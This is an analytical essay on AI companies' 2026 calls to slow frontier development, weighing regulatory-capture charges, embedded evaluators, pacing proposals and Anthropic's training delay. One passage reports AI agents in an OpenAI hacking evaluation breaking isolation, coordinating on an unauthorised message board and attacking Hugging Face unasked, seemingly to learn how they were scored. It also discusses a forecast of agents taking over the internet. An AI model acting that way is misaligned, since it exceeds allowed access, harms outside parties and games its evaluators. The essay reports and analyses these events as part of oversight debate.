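Metcalf's 2025 article "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture", which Longterm Wiki summarises, argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable because powerful companies can exploit it for economic or political advantage, and describes the injustices this could cause. The argument concerns AI safety rules in general, so it gives legislators a reason to read every such bill closely, including those written by the industry's opponents. Legislators cannot use it to identify which bills companies have captured.

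### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino promised clearer protection for state laws on evaluators and on companies' ability to shut down their models. He said the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said Amodei's newer proposals for slowing AI development were too recent for the draft to include.

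Calvin had asked more broadly what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine of its actions, including the draft bill, its enormous purchases of computing power and its use of AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with examples of what Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, building strong safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing Chinese customers. He called four of Calvin's examples ordinary business and agreed that Anthropic could have handled three others better, including the draft bill.

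Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even so, costs that large are good evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, though not of the draft bill's merit.

Amodei also defended Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". The company tries to build the most capable models so that it can show competitors how to do it safely, and he says this works far better from the front of the industry. He may be right, since companies do copy successful competitors. But on this theory nearly anything that helps Anthropic sell more also helps safety, so its managers have unusually little reason to notice when the two conflict. They could guard against this by saying in advance what would count as failure, such as competitors ignoring Anthropic's safety practices for two years while copying its products.

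## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow their own industry

On 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole AI industry should slow down. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

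The other reason was a break-in that July. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

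Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order. Each leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly an employee's access, to check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require the other companies to do the same. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

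*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki six days earlier as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement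 on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (webindia123, 2026). A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, so signing it is weak evidence of what a company would accept in a law.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It kept his June proposals for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. It would also require companies to assess the risks of every new frontier model, admit embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

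*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the other statements made that day. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

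Hassabis's endorsement commits Google to very little, since hardly anyone argues that humans should lose control. The OpenAI memo goes further, because it would require a company to hold back a product if it could not prove its safeguards work. Brockman helps fund Leading the Future's campaign against separate state laws, and the memo suggests what he might accept instead.

### Who would gain from going slower

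*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic was a market leader, and whether a slowdown helps a leader depends on which companies it slows.

Suppose a leader and a follower each improve their models by 10 points a month, and the follower is 60 points behind. The follower will reach the leader's present level in 6 months. If a law limits both companies to 5 points a month, the follower will need 12 months, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. If the law limits only models better than the leader's present one, the follower can still improve by 10 points a month for the first 6 months, which cuts the gap to 30 points. If only the leader slows to 5 points a month, the follower catches up in a year.

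Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". He is right about this, and his critics are also right that the version of the policy he prefers is the one that best protects his company's lead.

A slower race could make all the large AI companies more profitable. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a better one replaces it. The company makes a profit of $2 billion if the model is replaced after 8 months, and $6 billion if it is replaced after 12. Customers, meanwhile, would wait longer for better models. This is one reason competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. It is also one reason *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption from that law a ruse.

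Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. A company that wanted the slowdown only for safety would have little reason to prefer a private agreement, since a public agency could set the limit without the companies having to negotiate with each other.

A slowdown could also be very expensive for Anthropic. Fortune reported in November that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments would be harder to pay for if better models arrived late. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, so it can't easily absorb a long period of weak growth.

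New shareholders may want faster growth than a slowdown allows. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics think the IPO will test Anthropic's commitment to safety. But the shareholders cannot easily overrule the founders. According to Fortune's October account of the filing, a trust elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders controls 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Investors who dislike a slowdown can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but they can't vote to end it. If Anthropic's leaders abandon the policy, they will therefore find it hard to blame shareholders.

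### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, repeated his charge of regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that testing and assessment are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He thinks the plan cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Sacks's objection adds to the usual point about fixed costs, because the number of models matters as well as the size of the company. If each assessment costs $2 million, a large lab with one model pays $2 million, while a software firm that has adapted 50 small models for its customers pays $100 million. A law that covered all those models would be a disaster for the firm. But Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and a sensible threshold would exempt the firm's models. That exemption has a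 drawback too, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks has therefore given legislators a good reason to set the threshold carefully, but little reason to reject the plan.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, compares the AI companies to the airlines, one of Stigler's examples. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the comparison with capture in a September post about what capture looks like. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), Tyler Cowen agrees with Tabarrok that the standard model does not apply.

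The airlines already had a regulator that decided who could enter their market, while the AI companies are asking Congress for rules that do not exist yet. This difference may not reassure someone who fears that the companies will write those rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, accepts that "capture" is the wrong word but still calls the result robbery, arguing that big business has no need to capture regulations it created. Once there is a bill, people can settle much of this dispute by reading it, as they could with SB 53 and Anthropic's October draft.

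Cowen explains the companies' behaviour differently. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he argues that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI and sincerely believe the world would be best off if their own company won. Each already has plenty of money. They worry about safety, but Cowen thinks they worry more about losing the race.

If Cowen is right, the leaders should be happy to slow down together, because that preserves their positions, but very reluctant to slow down alone. Most of what they have done fits this. If he is right, their sincerity also offers the public little protection, because each leader will tend to think that any rule that helps him win is good for humanity.

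Cowen suggests watching what the companies spend on computing power, because it costs real money, and that spending was still rising in September. This test is useful but not decisive, because a company may have signed its contracts years ago, and it needs chips to serve existing customers and do safety research as well as to train new models. To tell whether a company is slowing down, observers would need to know how much of its computing power goes into making models more capable. Companies could publish that figure.

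### Do all the proposals favour Anthropic?

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the most careful case against Amodei, because he grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he is saying. He does not grant this to Altman or Musk. But Karpf argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way.

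The second essay came out ten weeks after Karpf's article, so readers can check his claim against more detailed proposals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the parts on state laws and liability.

| Proposal | How it could help Anthropic | How it could cost Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in every frontier company | Competitors would have to match what it already does | Outsiders could report its failures |
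| Compulsory testing, with power to block a model | Challengers might find the tests harder to afford | The government could block its newest model |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before a model helps build its successors | Close competitors would have to wait too | It could not use its best model for research straight away |
| A limit on the pace of progress | Its lead would last longer | Its data centres might take longer to pay for themselves |
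| States free to go further in most areas, and no weakening of liability | Little obvious benefit | More rules to follow and more lawsuits to fight |

Karpf is right about most of the proposals, but the last one is hard to explain as a way of helping Anthropic. It also contradicts the company's October draft, which would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Amodei moved toward his critics' position, though he did so after they had objected.

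Karpf's prediction that Amodei will revise his proposals when they become inconvenient has some support, since Anthropic has already dropped a promise to slow down on its own. But Karpf exaggerates when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In the first essay, Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and in the second he wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

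Karpf also thinks Amodei should have delayed the share sale if he was so worried, but going ahead with it is weaker evidence against his sincerity than it seems. Delaying the sale would not have slowed AI by itself, and someone who thinks a careful company should stay at the front of the industry would want the $81 billion. The sale still matters because it gave Anthropic thousands of new owners who expect it to grow.

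*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter about the article, makes the stronger claim that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. DuPont's history suggests otherwise, since its interests aligned with the public's for a few years before diverging again over the replacements for CFCs. Karpf does not need such a strong claim, because a law is justified if a company's interests sometimes conflict with the public's and nobody outside the company can make it choose the public's.

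### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think the companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, "called 'existential risk.'" Trent also finds it suspicious that the September essay appeared days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

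In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists three versions of the charge: that the warnings are hype, that they distract from present harms, and that they are a route to regulatory capture. He considers all three clearly false and offers three arguments.

His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who began warning the public about it in 2023. Yann LeCun, the third pioneer who shared a major prize with them,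 says he is not worried. But LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his stake should discount LeCun's reassurances too.

The survey contradicts the claim that only companies believe in these dangers, but its figure of "over half" may depend on the question's wording. In the same team's previous survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, depending on the wording. Researchers who know how to build AI also may not know how to forecast its effects. And a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and wants more safety research may still oppose a slowdown.

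Alexander's second argument is that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, while an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy, and Hedley suggested a coalition of AI labs to prevent such a race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

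This is good evidence of where Amodei's beliefs came from. As with the engineer who worried about brakes before founding a brake company, his later profits could have affected only how he has treated the evidence since and which solutions appeal to him. His concern about arms races is also much older than his view that 2026 is the right time to slow down.

Finally, Alexander argues that these plots would be incredibly stupid. This is partly persuasive, since most businesses would not try to impress customers by telling them that their products might kill them. But a risky strategy can still work, and warnings may attract talented staff, investors or invitations to advise governments even if they put off some customers. It would help to know whether Anthropic's sales rise after it issues a warning, but neither Trent nor Alexander establishes this.

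The warnings could also be both advertising and sincere, since a warning, like the brake maker's report, can be true, heartfelt and good for sales. Amodei's main example was an embarrassing failure by Anthropic's largest competitor, which was convenient when Anthropic was about to sell shares. But he added that similar, less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if it had been responsible for the break-in.

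Even if Alexander is right about everything, he has answered Trent but not Karpf, who already accepts that Amodei is sincere and objects to letting him design the rules.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose severe fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on the energy company Enron.

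Pay is one reason evaluators may not be independent. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns $80,000 has good reason to apply for a job there, and so to avoid annoying the company. Paying evaluators as much as Anthropic's staff would require funders, and the people with enough money tend to be investors in AI. Karpf also quotes SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

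These are good objections to a voluntary scheme, but the evaluators could still be useful. METR published damaging findings about OpenAI's agents in August, although it had no power over OpenAI. It may find it harder to criticise a company whose offices it shares. The evaluators at Anthropic have now started work, and the best test will be whether they ever publish something the company would rather have kept quiet.

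A law could deal with most of Karpf's worries. It could have a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, guarantee their right to publish, and bar them from working for a company they had recently evaluated. The proposal in Amodei's second essay would address some of these worries by making access compulsory and having the government license the organisations that test models. It is stricter than the October draft, which let evaluators certify themselves.

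### Six weeks of delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case so far of one of these companies slowing itself down. The company moved the start of *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

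The delay's cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost the company about $800 million, or 1% of what it raised in the share sale. That is a lot of money, but a company might pay it for a reputation for caution, so by the tests used for ExxonMobil's gifts the delay is only moderate evidence of sincerity. Amodei also announced the delay eleven days after the shares began trading, when the news could lower their price but no longer endanger the sale.

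The six-week delay may do even less for safety. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. It comes from the group's model, and different assumptions could change it a good deal.

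Lifland is more enthusiastic about another Anthropic commitment, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He predicts that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He predicts that the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Those figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous.

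The companies were also releasing better models while they called for a slowdown. OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 during the autumn. On 9 November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2. By the company's own figures, the model matched or beat human professionals on 41.3% of a set of freelance projects, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic therefore had a new product to sell when it announced its pause on releases three weeks later, and the pause will cost it little until a competitor releases a better one.

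None of this contradicts the September essay, which said progress would still seem fast. But it makes the essay harder to test, because a company can release a much better model and say it would otherwise have released an even better one. Amodei could fix this by stating in advance how much progress would be too much. If a competitor overtakes Anthropic and Anthropic still keeps its pause, that will be far better evidence of its sincerity than anything it did in November.

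### How much can outsiders check?

Legislators who doubt a company's motives can still use its warnings if someone else can check them. The Hugging Face break-in is the easiest to check, because it had a victim outside OpenAI and METR investigated it. But Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months trained models with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found this out only after the attack. A regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would have missed it too.

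Another warning came on 30 November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind some new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that experts thought the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power but were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. The warning was real, and outside experts could judge its urgency without having to trust Anthropic about the mathematics.

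Amodei's claim about recursive self-improvement is harder to check because the evidence is inside the companies. Outsiders have heard some of it from employees. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are not safe to release. Employees know more about these models than anyone else, but those who own shares also have a financial interest. Journalists cannot test the models because only staff can use them. Coxon's warning deserves extra weight because he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, which is evidence that he believed it, though he could still be wrong.

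The forecast about the internet is the hardest to check. Amodei said a group of agents *could* be capable of taking it over in 6 to 12 months, so if nothing has happened by September 2027, he can say the danger existed and companies were careful or lucky. Evaluators could make the forecast testable by building a sealed copy of a large computer network and measuring how much of it the agents can take over each month. Until then, the forecast is an informed opinion from someone with a lot at stake.

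### Is pacing a good policy?

The case for pacing does not depend on Amodei's character. Its main premise is that AI is becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control it, and the break-in is some evidence for that. If the premise is true, extra time is valuable as long as researchers can use it. Amodei thinks they can, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying.

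Delay would also lead to deaths, because Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and some people would die waiting for those cures. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 12 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if the same year lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, and the delay would be well worth it. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million lives, fewer than the 12 million lost. This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would make the case for delay much stronger.

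The disagreement is therefore largely about how much an extra year would improve safety. Amodei expects a year or two to help a great deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

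Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone. If China is two years behind and the United States slows down for three, the most powerful AI may come from developers not bound by American law. The objection is convenient for Anthropic, because it rules out the policy that would cost the company most. But Lifland, who does not sell AI models, accepts part of it, since he would not let the United States fall behind if negotiations failed.

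A slowdown of any length is worthwhile only if companies use the time well. Amodei says this himself, but his waiting period controls what a company does with its new model, not what its researchers do in the meantime. Congress could require companies to report how much of their staff and computing power went into safety during each waiting period, and let the embedded evaluators check the figures.
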